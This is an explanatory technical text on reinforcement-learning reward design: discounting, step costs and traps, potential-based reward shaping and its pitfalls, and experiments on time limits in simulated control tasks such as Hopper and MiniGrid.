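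The formula from the deterministic case, return = Q + γ^(T−1)(r_g − Q), explains why adding a step cost does not help a discounted agent here. Q is again the value of never arriving and r_g the reward on arrival. When the arrival time T depends on chance, the average becomes

expected return = Q + (r_g − Q) × E[γ^(T−1)]

with γ^(T−1) counted as zero in runs that never arrive. The last factor is exactly the expected return under a terminal-only reward of 1. With a step cost, Q is negative and r_g − Q is positive, so the step cost shifts and stretches every policy's return without changing their order. At γ = 0.95 and a step cost of 0.01, the safe route is worth 0.477 and the bridge 0.718. A step cost of 1,000 would give different numbers and the same winner. A discounted eternity in the pit costs only c/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 in this case.

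If the pit ends the episode, the discount and the step cost both push the agent towards the bridge. Neither γ = 0.99 nor a step cost of 0.01 is enough alone to move it off the safe route, but together they make the safe route worth 0.782 and the bridge 0.834, so the agent takes the bridge. If the pit does not end the episode, the same two settings keep the agent on the safe route, so its choice depends on whether the simulator resets after a fall.

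Simulators also tend to stop eventually, which weakens the undiscounted guarantee. Suppose a time limit of H steps cuts off an agent stuck in the pit. The bridge then takes 3.6 + 0.1H steps on average, counting failed runs. If H is 84 or more, the bridge takes at least as many steps on average as the safe route's 12, so the safe route remains optimal at any step cost. If H is 20, the bridge takes 5.6 steps on average and is the better choice when the step cost is above about 0.016.

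A more direct remedy is to remove the traps from the planning problem. Koenig proves that if the agent can reach the goal from every state, a discounted optimal plan reaches it. He therefore deletes every state from which the goal is out of reach, along with every action that might lead to one. Koenig and Liu build their "Selective State-Deletion Method" for the same purpose. In the running example, this removes the pit, the jump and the bridge, and leaves the safe route as the quickest way to the goal at any discount. The method works only if the traps are known, but an agent learning by trial and error may have to fall into a trap to find it.

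Both the deletion and the guarantee also need a route that is certain to succeed. If the safe route carried a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into an unending pit, every route to the goal would have an infinite expected cost, so the safe route and the bridge would tie under undiscounted step costs. Deleting the risky actions would leave no route to the goal. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado treat how to compare policies that may fail as a central question in planning under uncertainty. One answer they describe, the "dual criterion", ranks policies by their probability of success and uses cost only to break ties. Koenig and Simmons suggest keeping costs finite by letting the agent stop anywhere, with a penalty for stopping short of the goal, though the agent may then decide to give up.

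### Giving up

Under a discounted terminal-only reward, giving up earns zero and any chance of success earns more on average, so the agent tries to reach the goal, though it may take a reckless route.

Step costs change this because each step of an attempt lowers its return. If a route lasts T steps and succeeds with probability p, and failure ends the episode, the attempt is worth p − cT, while ending the episode on the first step is worth −c. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if c is below p/(T − 1), which is 0.9/3 = 0.3 for the bridge and 1/11 ≈ 0.09 for the safe route.

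The limit falls as the goal moves further away, so a step cost that works on a small map can fail on a larger one. If the safe route and the bridge are both 100 steps longer and there is a pit next to the start, the bridge still beats the safe route only at step costs above 0.0125, because it still saves eight steps. But at any step cost above 1/111, or about 0.009, jumping into the pit beats both. As the step cost rises, the agent switches directly from the safe route to jumping, and the bridge is never its best option. A designer who chose 0.01 for the small map would get an agent that jumps into the pit on the larger one.

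Increasing the goal reward raises all these limits in proportion. A penalty for ending in the pit has a similar effect. With a penalty of d, the safe route is better than the bridge while c is below 0.0125(1 + d), and the bridge is better than the jump while c is below 0.3(1 + d). A penalty of 1 therefore doubles both limits.

A large enough penalty for falling can also keep a discounted agent off the bridge. The penalty has to exceed 9 − 10γ^8, which is about 2.4 at γ = 0.95 and 4.7 at γ = 0.9. A penalty of 9 suffices at any discount, because it makes the bridge worth nothing on average. But where the bridge is the only route and there is no step cost, a penalty above 9 brings back giving up, because a discounted agent then does best to wait at the start forever.

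### The four-by-three grid

The best-known illustration of these regimes is a grid in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows, and the middle square of the second column is blocked. The top right corner ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the square below it ends the episode with −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. There is no discounting, and every step that doesn't end the episode earns a reward r.

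The textbook prints the ranges of r in which a given policy is optimal, and the third and fourth editions give different numbers.

| Behaviour | Third edition | Fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| heads for the nearest exit, even the −1 | r below −1.6284 | r below −1.6497 |
| takes short routes past the −1 exit | −0.4278 to −0.0850 | −0.7311 to −0.4526 |
| takes no risk of the −1 exit | −0.0221 to 0 | −0.0274 to 0 |
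| avoids both exits forever | r above 0 | r above 0 |

Solving the grid's equations explains most of the disagreement between the editions. When the penalty per step is close to zero, an agent beside the −1 exit pushes against the blocked square until it slips up or down, because every other move risks entering the exit. An agent below the exit pushes against the bottom wall for the same reason. As the penalty grows, the agent below the exit stops doing this at r = −0.0221 and the agent beside it stops at r = −0.0274, so each edition gives the threshold for a different change of policy.

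The agent takes more risk as the penalty for each step grows. From the bottom of the third column, the short route to the goal takes three moves and passes the −1 exit, while the long way round takes seven. The agent switches to the short route when the reward per step falls to −0.0448. From the next square to the left, it switches at −0.0850.

When the step reward falls to −0.4526, an agent directly below the −1 exit begins to step into it on purpose. This threshold separates the two middle ranges in the table, so from that square the third edition's agent still walks round the exit while the fourth edition's steps into it. By −1.6497 the agent also steps into the exit from the square beside it, although the goal is only two moves away. The policy does not change at the third edition's −0.4278 and −1.6284, which appear to be slight miscalculations of −0.4526 and −1.6497.

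The grid therefore has the same order of regimes as the icy bridge, from caution to risk to giving up. A single policy can also mix these regimes. At r = −0.5, for example, the agent gives up from one square and heads for the goal from all the others.

### A discount close enough to 1

Raising γ addresses the worry that discounted agents are reckless. In the running example, any value between about 0.987 and 1 keeps the agent on the safe route and still makes it hurry. The theorem on Blackwell-optimal policies in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* shows why this works in general for tasks of limited length, and the paper uses the theorem to justify training language models with a discount.

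The argument rests on an approximation. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful runs, and ε = 1 − γ. Then

expected return ≈ p × (1 − ε(L − 1))

and the error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², where H is the longest possible episode. As γ approaches 1, ε shrinks towards zero and the return approaches p. A policy with a lower probability of success must therefore lose to one with a higher probability once γ is close enough to 1. If two policies have the same p, the term with L decides, and the one with the shorter successful runs wins. A policy that stays optimal all the way to γ = 1 has to pass both tests, which is what the paper's Theorem 3.6 states.

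The approximation gives 0.9(1 − 3ε) for the bridge and 1 − 11ε for the safe route. These are equal at ε = 0.012, or γ = 0.988, close to the exact value of 0.987. On longer tasks, γ must be much closer to 1 to keep the error small. With H = 1,000, the error bound is about 50 at γ = 0.99, which is useless for returns between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9999, it falls to 0.005.

The Blackwell discount factor is the smallest discount factor above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. The paper credits the concept to Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) and proves that the factor is below 1 whenever the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. The same holds for any finite collection of tasks, since a designer can take the highest value among them. A neural network can represent a continuum of policies, so the paper also considers a trained model that always takes its most probable action,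 which leaves a finite set.

A designer cannot work out how close γ must be to 1 to deter risky shortcuts without knowing which shortcuts the environment contains. An agent prefers a shortcut that saves k steps and fails with probability q whenever γ is below (1 − q)^(1/k). This threshold is 0.987 for a shortcut that saves 8 steps and fails 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.99999 for one that saves 800 steps and fails 1 per cent of the time.

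Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this difficulty is unavoidable. They describe an environment with four states, in which the agent picks one of two actions at the start. One action leads straight to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The other leads to a waiting state, where each step has a small chance of reaching the goal. As long as that chance is above zero, the agent eventually arrives, though the wait can be extremely long.

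Suppose the chance of success per step in the waiting state is 0.001. The slow action is certain to succeed, taking 1,001 steps on average. Under a terminal-only reward with γ = 0.99, its value is 0.09, so the agent prefers the fast action even if that fails 90 per cent of the time. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the slow action's value to 0.91, but if the chance per step falls to 0.00001, the value drops to 0.09 again. For any discount factor below 1, a small enough chance per step makes the agent prefer the unreliable fast action.

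More elaborate rewards have the same problem. Alur and colleagues allow any reward function, including one that depends on everything the agent has done, provided that the designer fixes it and the discount before knowing the transition probabilities. Their proof starts from the case in which the agent can never leave the waiting state, so a correct reward function must make the fast action better by some margin. They then give the agent a tiny chance of leaving, which makes the slow action certain to succeed eventually, and give the fast action a tiny chance of failing. If these changes are small enough, discounting keeps them from closing the margin, and the agent still picks the fast action even though it is now the wrong one.

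Some reported methods work for every discount factor above a threshold, including for goals more complicated than reaching a state. The threshold always depends on the transition probabilities. If those probabilities are unknown, a designer can choose a high discount factor but can't be sure it exceeds the threshold.

Dropping the discount solves this problem but creates another. Alur and colleagues show that an agent can maximise its chance of arriving if it receives a reward of 1 on every step after reaching the goal and maximises the average reward over an endless run. That average equals the probability of success, however late the agent arrives. But the best policy can then flip when a transition probability changes by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, the slow action is worthless if the chance of leaving the waiting state is exactly zero, but certain to succeed if that chance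 is one in a billion. An agent could not distinguish these cases in any practical number of trials. A discounted agent would treat them as almost the same, which makes its policy less sensitive to estimation errors but also explains why it can miss a route that is certain to succeed.

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) found a related result for penalties, where the size needed depends on the probability of failure. Their agent should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state, such as a collision with a wall. One action passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other reaches the goal safely with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. Only the second action can succeed, so it is the right choice whenever p is below 1. At γ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, any penalty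 above 0.16 per step in a bad state makes the agent choose it. At p = 0.3 no penalty does, because the expected discounted penalty for getting stuck is always larger than the penalty for a single step in a bad state.

In this example, a higher discount factor narrows the range of slip probabilities for which a penalty can work. A suitable penalty exists only if the slip probability p is below 1 − γ, which is 20 per cent at γ = 0.8 but only 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. The limit falls because the penalties for being stuck add up over a longer horizon. Moving γ towards 1 therefore helps when the only reward comes at the goal, but it can backfire once the designer has added penalties along the way.

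Littman and colleagues solve their example by giving the agent one bit of memory that records whether it has touched a bad state, so that only the first contact counts. Their specification language, GLTL, also gives each requirement a constant chance of expiring at every step. This chance acts as a discount, and without it the agent could not learn from a finite number of trials. If the requirement were to reach the goal without falling into the pit, an expiry chance above about 1.3 per cent per step would make the agent choose the icy bridge again.

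## Theory of potential-based shaping: changing intermediate rewards without changing the best policy

If an agent wanders for thousands of episodes without reaching the goal, its designer will want to reward it for progress along the way. Researchers call this reward shaping. The agent trains on the original reward plus a bonus, but the designer still measures success by the original reward alone.

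A careless bonus can change which policy is optimal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of an agent that loses 1 on every step along a track and earns 100 at the end. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, the agent gains 2 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back. It can then gain 1 per round trip by shuttling between two squares, and without a discount its total reward grows without limit if it never finishes. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles for a similar reason.

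### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

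Under standard conditions, adding a potential-based shaping bonus provably does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer picks.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses along one run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The first step brings γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second brings γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which the return multiplies by γ, giving γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) that the agent gained on the first step disappears on the second. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, so the whole sum collapses to

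γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the run never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^T shrinks to zero as T grows. The agent cannot influence the state it starts in, so the bonus lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

As Klassen points out, the shift is the same for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.02 short of the best return without shaping still falls 0.02 short with it. The cancellation happens in every run, not just on average, so the spread of returns doesn't change either.

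### A chain of three states

A chain has a start S, a midpoint M and a goal G. The agent can move from S to M and from M to G, or wait at M any number of times. It earns a reward of 1 on reaching G, and γ is 0.9. To draw the agent towards M, the designer sets the potential to 0 at S, 2 at M and 0 at G.

Moving from S to M then gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Each wait at M gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and moving from M to G gives 0 − 2 = −2. The discounted bonuses add up to 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 if the agent goes straight to the goal, and to 1.8 − 0.18 − 1.62 = 0 if it waits once. If it waits forever, it gets −0.2 on every step after the first, and the discounted total of −1.8 also cancels the first bonus.

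The bonus works like a loan of 1.8 at 11.1 per cent interest a step. The agent receives 1.8 for reaching M, loses 0.2 for every step it stays there and loses 2 when it leaves. The interest rate is (1 − γ)/γ, which Dewanto and Gallagher read into the discount factor. A potential of −2 at M works like a deposit instead. The agent loses 1.8 on arrival, receives 0.2 for every step it waits and receives 2 when it leaves. The discounted total is still zero, so the positive reward for waiting gives the agent no incentive to stay.

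Suppose the designer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Moving to M then brings 2, waiting brings 0 and moving to G brings −2, so the agent can collect the 2 at M and delay giving it back without a shaping penalty.

| What the agent does | Original return | With the correct bonus | With the plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes straight to the goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| waits once at M | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
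| waits at M forever | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under the plain difference, every wait raises the return because it postpones the deduction of 2, so waiting forever becomes optimal. Parr (2024) mentions in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount. This mistake is easy to make because the two forms are identical at γ = 1.

The plain difference exceeds the correct bonus by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step, so an agent that waits at M collects an extra 0.2 a step. A constant reward per step keeps an agent away from a goal worth 1 once it exceeds 1 − γ, or 0.1 here. The plain difference therefore does harm in this chain when the potential of M is above 1. Raising γ does not help, because the extra reward and the limit are both proportional to 1 − γ, so the threshold stays at 1. M is worth exactly 1 to an agent that acts optimally, so even when the potential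 is a perfect estimate of M's value, the plain difference makes waiting at M as good as finishing.

A related mistake has the opposite effect. If the designer raises the agent's γ to 0.99 but the bonus still uses 0.9, the reward for every step that ends at M is (0.99 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.18 too low. This acts as an unintended step cost and gives the agent an additional reason to hurry.

### What makes other bonuses unsafe

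Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no change to the rewards is sure to keep the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Parr puts this in terms of an opponent who can exploit any bonus that does not come from a potential by choosing the right task.

That task comes from comparing two ways of ending an episode from a state s, either directly or through another state s′. Let Φ(s) be minus the bonus for going directly from s to the end. If the bonus adds the same total to both routes for every choice of s and s′, then F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′) = −Φ(s), which is the potential-based formula for F rearranged. Any other bonus therefore favours one route for at least one pair of states. If the original rewards favour the other route by a smaller margin, the bonus reverses the agent's choice.

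For instance, a designer gives a reward of 0.5 for reaching a checkpoint and never subtracts it later. If all routes lead through the checkpoint and the agent cannot return to it, this bonus does not change the best policy. But if the agent can also reach the goal directly in one step, for a return of 1, the bonus makes the two-step route through the checkpoint more attractive. It raises that route's return from 0.9 to 1.4, so the agent takes the detour.

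The converse is that no other form of shaping is safe for all possible transition probabilities, but a designer who knows the environment has more freedom to use other forms. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a single-author review preprint, warns against reading the converse as proof that every useful bonus must be potential-based.

How much more is a question that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answer exactly. They fix the environment and the discount factor and ask which changes of reward keep the set of optimal policies. A new reward R₂ does so if and only if there is a function Ψ on the states for which

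E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Here E is the average over possible next states, and Ψ serves as the value function of the new reward. Potential-based shaping always meets this condition, but many other changes do too.

In the chain, for example, paying the agent 0.05 for every wait at M leaves the best policy unchanged, although no potential produces this bonus, since a potential would also have to change the rewards for entering and leaving M. With Ψ at its old values of 0.9, 1 and 0 for S, M and G, leaving M is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, so leaving is still the only optimal action. With a payment of 0.2, waiting would be worth 1.1, more than leaving, and the condition would fail.

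The two kinds of change have different effects on an agent that makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that chooses each action with a probability that depends on how much worse it is than the best one. Only two kinds of reward change leave these probabilities unchanged: potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average. The payment of 0.05 halves the loss from waiting at M, from 0.1 to 0.05. If the agent's choices follow the usual exponential formula with a sensitivity of 10, the payment raises the share of the time it waits from 27 to 38 per cent. Potential-based shaping of any size would leave that share at 27 per cent.

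Some methods reach the same guarantee by adding a bonus of any kind and subtracting it later. Bahrpeyma describes one by Forbes and colleagues, Generalized Reward Matching, for tasks that end. It subtracts every bonus before the episode ends, increasing the amount to offset the discount. At γ = 0.9, if the method subtracts a bonus of 0.5 three steps later, the deduction is 0.5/0.9³, or about 0.69. The agent therefore cannot gain by collecting these bonuses, even if they reward novelty and depend on everything it has done so far.

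### Where the episode stops

The cancellation leaves γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the state in which the run ends. Grześ shows that this term can change the best policy, using a task with two endings. The first ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The step into the first brings 100 + 10γ and the step into the second brings 1,000γ, so the agent picks the second for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

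Grześ had earlier proposed setting the bonus on the final step to zero. He now points out that this does not solve the problem, because the states just before the two endings can also have unequal potentials. The final potential has to be zero instead. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent had built up, just as it subtracted 2 in the chain.

In the running example, a designer might set the potential of the goal to zero but forget to do the same for the pit. Suppose the potentials measure nearness to the goal, and the pit is close to it. At γ = 0.99, the safe route should be worth 0.022 more than the bridge. But an agent that takes the bridge has a one in ten chance of falling into the pit on step 4, and falling now earns it the pit's potential. This adds 0.096 times that potential to the value of the bridge. If the pit's potential is above 0.23, the bridge is worth more than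 the safe route. If it is 1, jumping straight into the pit is worth 0.99, more than either route.

This happens only if the fall ends the episode. If the agent stays in the pit forever, it receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1) times the pit's potential at every step, where γ is the discount factor. The discounted sum of these rewards cancels the contribution of the pit's potential to the shaping reward for the fall.

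Time limits cause the same trouble less visibly, because they can stop a run in any state. In the chain, an agent that waits at M until the cut-off on step H keeps 2 × 0.9^H. With a limit of five steps that is 1.18, against 0.9 for going to the goal, so waiting is better. The amount shrinks as the limit grows, and from eight steps on, going to the goal is better. Without discounting, waiting is better at any limit, because the agent keeps the full 2 and the goal is worth only 1.

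Grześ fixes this by counting the potential as zero in whatever state the episode stops. If the time limit cuts the agent off at M, it gets a bonus of −2 on its last step, and its bonuses again add up to zero. In episodes where the agent passes through M and continues, the potential of M can stay at 2.

Setting the potential of the stopping state to zero works only if the algorithm also assigns that state zero future value. Some algorithms instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. A correct estimate of the shaped return is already lower than the unshaped return by the potential of the stopping state, so it cancels the leftover shaping term. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract the potential twice.

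The guarantee can also fail when a terminal-only reward has no discount or time limit. At γ = 1, the version of the theorem in Klassen's slides requires every policy to reach a final state eventually, and this requirement is not met if the agent can wait forever. In the chain, an agent that reaches M and then waits forever keeps the bonus of 2 it received there, while finishing is worth 1. Without the bonus, waiting forever would be worth nothing. A discount restores the guarantee, and so does a time limit if the potential counts as zero at the cut-off.

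In undiscounted tasks where every run ends, Grześ allows all endings to share the same nonzero potential, because this adds the same amount to every run's return. With a discount, the amount depends on when the agent arrives, so this exception no longer applies. A potential of C at the goal acts like an increase of γC in the goal reward. In the flower-bed example at γ = 0.99, that would raise the penalty needed to keep the agent off the flowers, even though the designer only meant to guide it.

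### Potentials that change during training

A designer often has no good potential at the start. Many methods therefore learn one as they go, for example by using the agent's current estimate of each state's value. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, observed that the existing proofs assumed a fixed potential, and extended the result to potentials that change. The bonus for a step becomes

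γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

where Φ_old is the potential in force when the agent leaves s and Φ_new the one in force when it arrives in s′. The amount the agent gains on arriving in a state is then always the amount it gives up on leaving, however often the potential has changed in between.

Suppose the potential of M drops from 2 to 1 while the agent waits there once. With the correct pairing, the shaping rewards for the three steps are 1.8, 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 and −1, and their discounted sum is zero. If the program uses a single version of the potential for each step, the shaping reward for waiting is −0.2, as it was before the drop, and the sum is 0.81. The sum is positive because the agent is rewarded for entering M when its potential is 2 but penalized for leaving when its potential is only 1. The agent's total return is 1.62, compared with 0.9 for going straight to the goal, so an agent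 that could foresee the drop would wait for it.

Bahrpeyma examines how well this guarantee holds in current systems, many of which store past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the program recalculates the potential of the state a stored step led to but keeps the old potential of the state it started from, the terms no longer match and the guarantee fails. If it recalculates both potentials, each batch of training uses a proper shaping bonus. But the bonus changes with the next recalculation, so the algorithm has to learn from a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well it does this.

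If a neural network produces the potential, the programmer has to set it to zero at final states, because the network will not do so by itself. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or memory, the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies applies only to a larger problem whose states include those quantities. Bahrpeyma cautions that this does not establish that the original task's optimal policies remain optimal.

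### Shaping as a first guess

For the simplest algorithms, the designer can get the same effect as a fixed potential by adjusting the initial action values before training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a short 2003 note by Wiewiora, proves this by comparing two agents that use Q-learning with a table of action values. One agent receives the shaping bonus, while the other receives no bonus but starts with each state's potential added to all of that state's action values.

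After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the second agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of

r + γ × (best value in s′) − (value of the action taken in s)

The second agent's values exceed the first agent's by Φ(s) in the current state and by Φ(s′) in the next. Its correction therefore contains an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the bonus the first agent receives. Given the same experience, both agents make identical corrections at every step, so their value tables always differ only by the potentials. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect any rule that chooses actions based only on the differences between their values. Wiewiora notes that nearly all rules in use are of this kind.

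In the chain, for example, suppose both agents move their estimates halfway towards each new observation. The agent without a bonus starts with a value of 2 for both waiting at M and leaving it. Waiting once lowers the value of waiting to 1.9, and leaving once lowers the value of leaving to 1.5. The agent with the bonus starts at 0 for both and reaches −0.1 and −0.5, so both agents' values change by the same amounts.

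Both agents now value waiting above leaving, although the true values are 0.9 for waiting and 1 for leaving. If they always pick the action with the higher estimated value, they will wait five times on their next visit to M before they leave. The potential of 2 was too high, and the agents have to unlearn it. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the agents can wait unnecessarily during training.

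A potential that is too low can do more damage, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged, because choosing a potential means choosing the agent's initial values. Wiewiora draws on earlier results showing that if these values lie below the true ones, the time an agent takes to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. With optimistic values and no randomness in the environment, the time grows only polynomially.

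Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of states should use the potentials as the initial values and leave the reward unchanged. The equivalence between shaping and initial values also holds for several related algorithms, including Sarsa. Bahrpeyma adds that this equivalence should not be assumed for neural networks, where one correction changes the values of many states. Shaping may therefore have effects there that initial values do not.

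### What shaping cannot repair

Potential-based shaping is safe because it preserves the optimal policies, but this also limits what it can do. If the time settings make an agent following those policies rush, take risks or ignore delay, shaping will not change that.

At γ = 0.95, the icy bridge is worth 0.772 and the safe route 0.569. To discourage the agent from crossing the bridge, a designer might give each of its squares a potential of −1. The shaping reward is then −0.95 for stepping onto the bridge, 0.05 for each further step on it, and 1 for the last step, whether the agent lands on the goal or in the pit. The discounted sum of these rewards is zero, so the bridge is still worth 0.203 more than the safe route. To keep the agent off the bridge, the designer has to raise γ or add a penalty for falling into the pit that no other reward cancels.

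Another theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies, for any γ below 1, to an agent that can rank all gambles between runs as well as single runs. For example, it can compare a certain arrival after 12 steps with a 90 per cent chance of arriving after 4. The only reward changes that preserve every such ranking are positive rescaling, potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to steps the agent can never take. The running example has only one starting state, so no potential can alter any of these rankings. The cautious agents in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, which apply a risk measure to the return, would also choose as before, because shaping shifts all their returns by the same amount.

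Likewise, giving the flower bed a low potential penalizes the agent when it steps onto the bed and returns the penalty when it steps off. At γ = 0.99, the route across the flowers is still better because it is one step shorter. Only a penalty that is not returned can keep the agent on the gravel.

Shaping doesn't make dawdling suboptimal either. The bonus subtracts that state's potential from the value of every action in a state, so if waiting and moving are equally valuable without it, they remain so with it. The bonus may still affect which of them a learning algorithm settles on.

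A potential that falls by 0.01 at each time step does not get around this, because the potential has to return to zero when the episode ends. An agent that arrives on step T loses 0.01 on each earlier step, as it would under a step cost, but receives 0.01 × (T − 1) on the last step, which cancels those losses. If the designer lets the potential keep falling at the end instead, the agent loses 0.01T in total. It then hurries, because the bonus has become an ordinary step cost, which changes the objective.

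## Experiments on time settings: simulated agents and robots

A time setting's effect on learning can matter more than its effect on the optimal policy. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025, and later work has refined some of their results.

### A time limit the agent cannot see

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues built a small grid with two goals, one in the top right corner with a reward of 50 and one in the bottom left with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. The best plan is to walk to a goal if one is close enough and otherwise to stay put.

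They trained agents on this grid with Q-learning at γ = 0.99. An agent with a separate table of values for each number of remaining steps learned the best plan. An agent that saw only its position learned to head for the nearest goal from every cell, even when it could not arrive in time.

The confusion arises because Q-learning leaves out the estimated value of the next cell when the episode has just ended. An agent in the middle of the grid may have three steps left, or two, or one. In about a third of its visits the episode ends after the move, and the agent cannot tell these visits from the others. It therefore learns an average:

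value of a cell = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. By this formula, a cell two moves from the goal is worth 31.3, a cell three moves away 19.7 and a cell four moves away 12.0. But an agent four moves away can't arrive within three steps, so the correct value there is 0.

A policy based on position alone could solve this grid, because an agent that sets off only when a goal is within reach always has enough time. The failure therefore comes from the learning algorithm. Algorithms that learn from the total reward of whole episodes avoid it because they never add an estimated value for the next cell.

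In another task, no algorithm can make up for a missing clock. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and −1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. If the episode lasts three steps or more, an agent without a clock does best by never jumping.

Pardo and colleagues propose a different remedy for each of two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should see how much time remains. If the limit exists only to restart training from varied positions, the algorithm should treat reaching it as an interruption and add the estimated value of the last state, as it would on any other step, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. On the two-goal grid, an agent trained this way always walks to the goal worth 50, which is the best plan when time is unlimited. An agent trained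 with neither remedy learned a policy that was wrong both with and without a time limit.

A third task resembles the icy bridge under a time limit. A car is stuck in a queue, nine slots from an exit that gives a reward of 1. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time but causes a crash 10 per cent of the time, which ends the episode. One slot from the exit with one step left, the car should overtake. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of getting out. Overtaking at once gives it 88 per cent, assuming that the remaining 10 per cent of attempts leave it where it was. An agent with a clock learned to adapt its risks to the time left. Agents without one learned various worse strategies, depending on the random seed used in training.

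### Clocks and cut-offs in control tasks

The larger experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each version. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, except in one task with a limit of 50.

At γ = 0.99, the versions with and without a clock often performed equally well at first, but then the one without a clock stopped improving. On tasks such as walking, a better agent stays upright longer and so reaches the time limit more often. Without a clock, it then gets different returns from states that look the same. At γ = 1 the differences were larger, because rewards lost at the cut-off count in full, and training without a clock often broke down.

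One of these tasks, Hopper, rewards a one-legged robot for moving forward and gives it a bonus for staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, when a fall would no longer reduce its total reward. Without a clock and at γ = 1, the agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus. A bonus also kept the agent in an earlier example from reaching its goal.

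A robot that dives at the end of every episode is useless if it has to keep moving, so Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper with partial-episode bootstrapping. Training episodes lasted only 200 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures), but the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The method also greatly outperformed ordinary PPO on a task where a ball earns a reward of 1 each time it pushes a cube to a target. Training episodes for this task lasted 50 steps, about enough to reach one target, while the test lasted 1,000.

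The treatment of the time limit also explained Zhang and Sutton's earlier finding that Q-learning could get much worse when it learned from a larger store of past steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this over 30 runs in a grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Once they bootstrapped at the cut-off, the size of the store had almost no effect.

The benefit depends on how often the limit matters. Pardo and colleagues note that agents without a clock often do reasonably well, for instance when limits are so long that episodes seldom reach them, when the agent can infer the time from what it observes, or when a strong discount hides the difference. In 2022 the maintainers of Gym, the standard library that supplied these control tasks, changed it to report separately whether an episode reached a true end or ran out of time, though programmers still have to use this information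 correctly.

### A step cost inside MiniGrid's reward

MiniGrid is a widely used collection of small grid tasks in which an agent typically has to find a goal, sometimes after fetching keys and opening doors. By default it gives nothing for failure, and for success it gives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

This reward arrives only at the end of an episode, but it includes a step cost of 0.9 divided by the step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, each step reduces the reward for success by 0.009, so even without discounting the agent has a reason to finish sooner.

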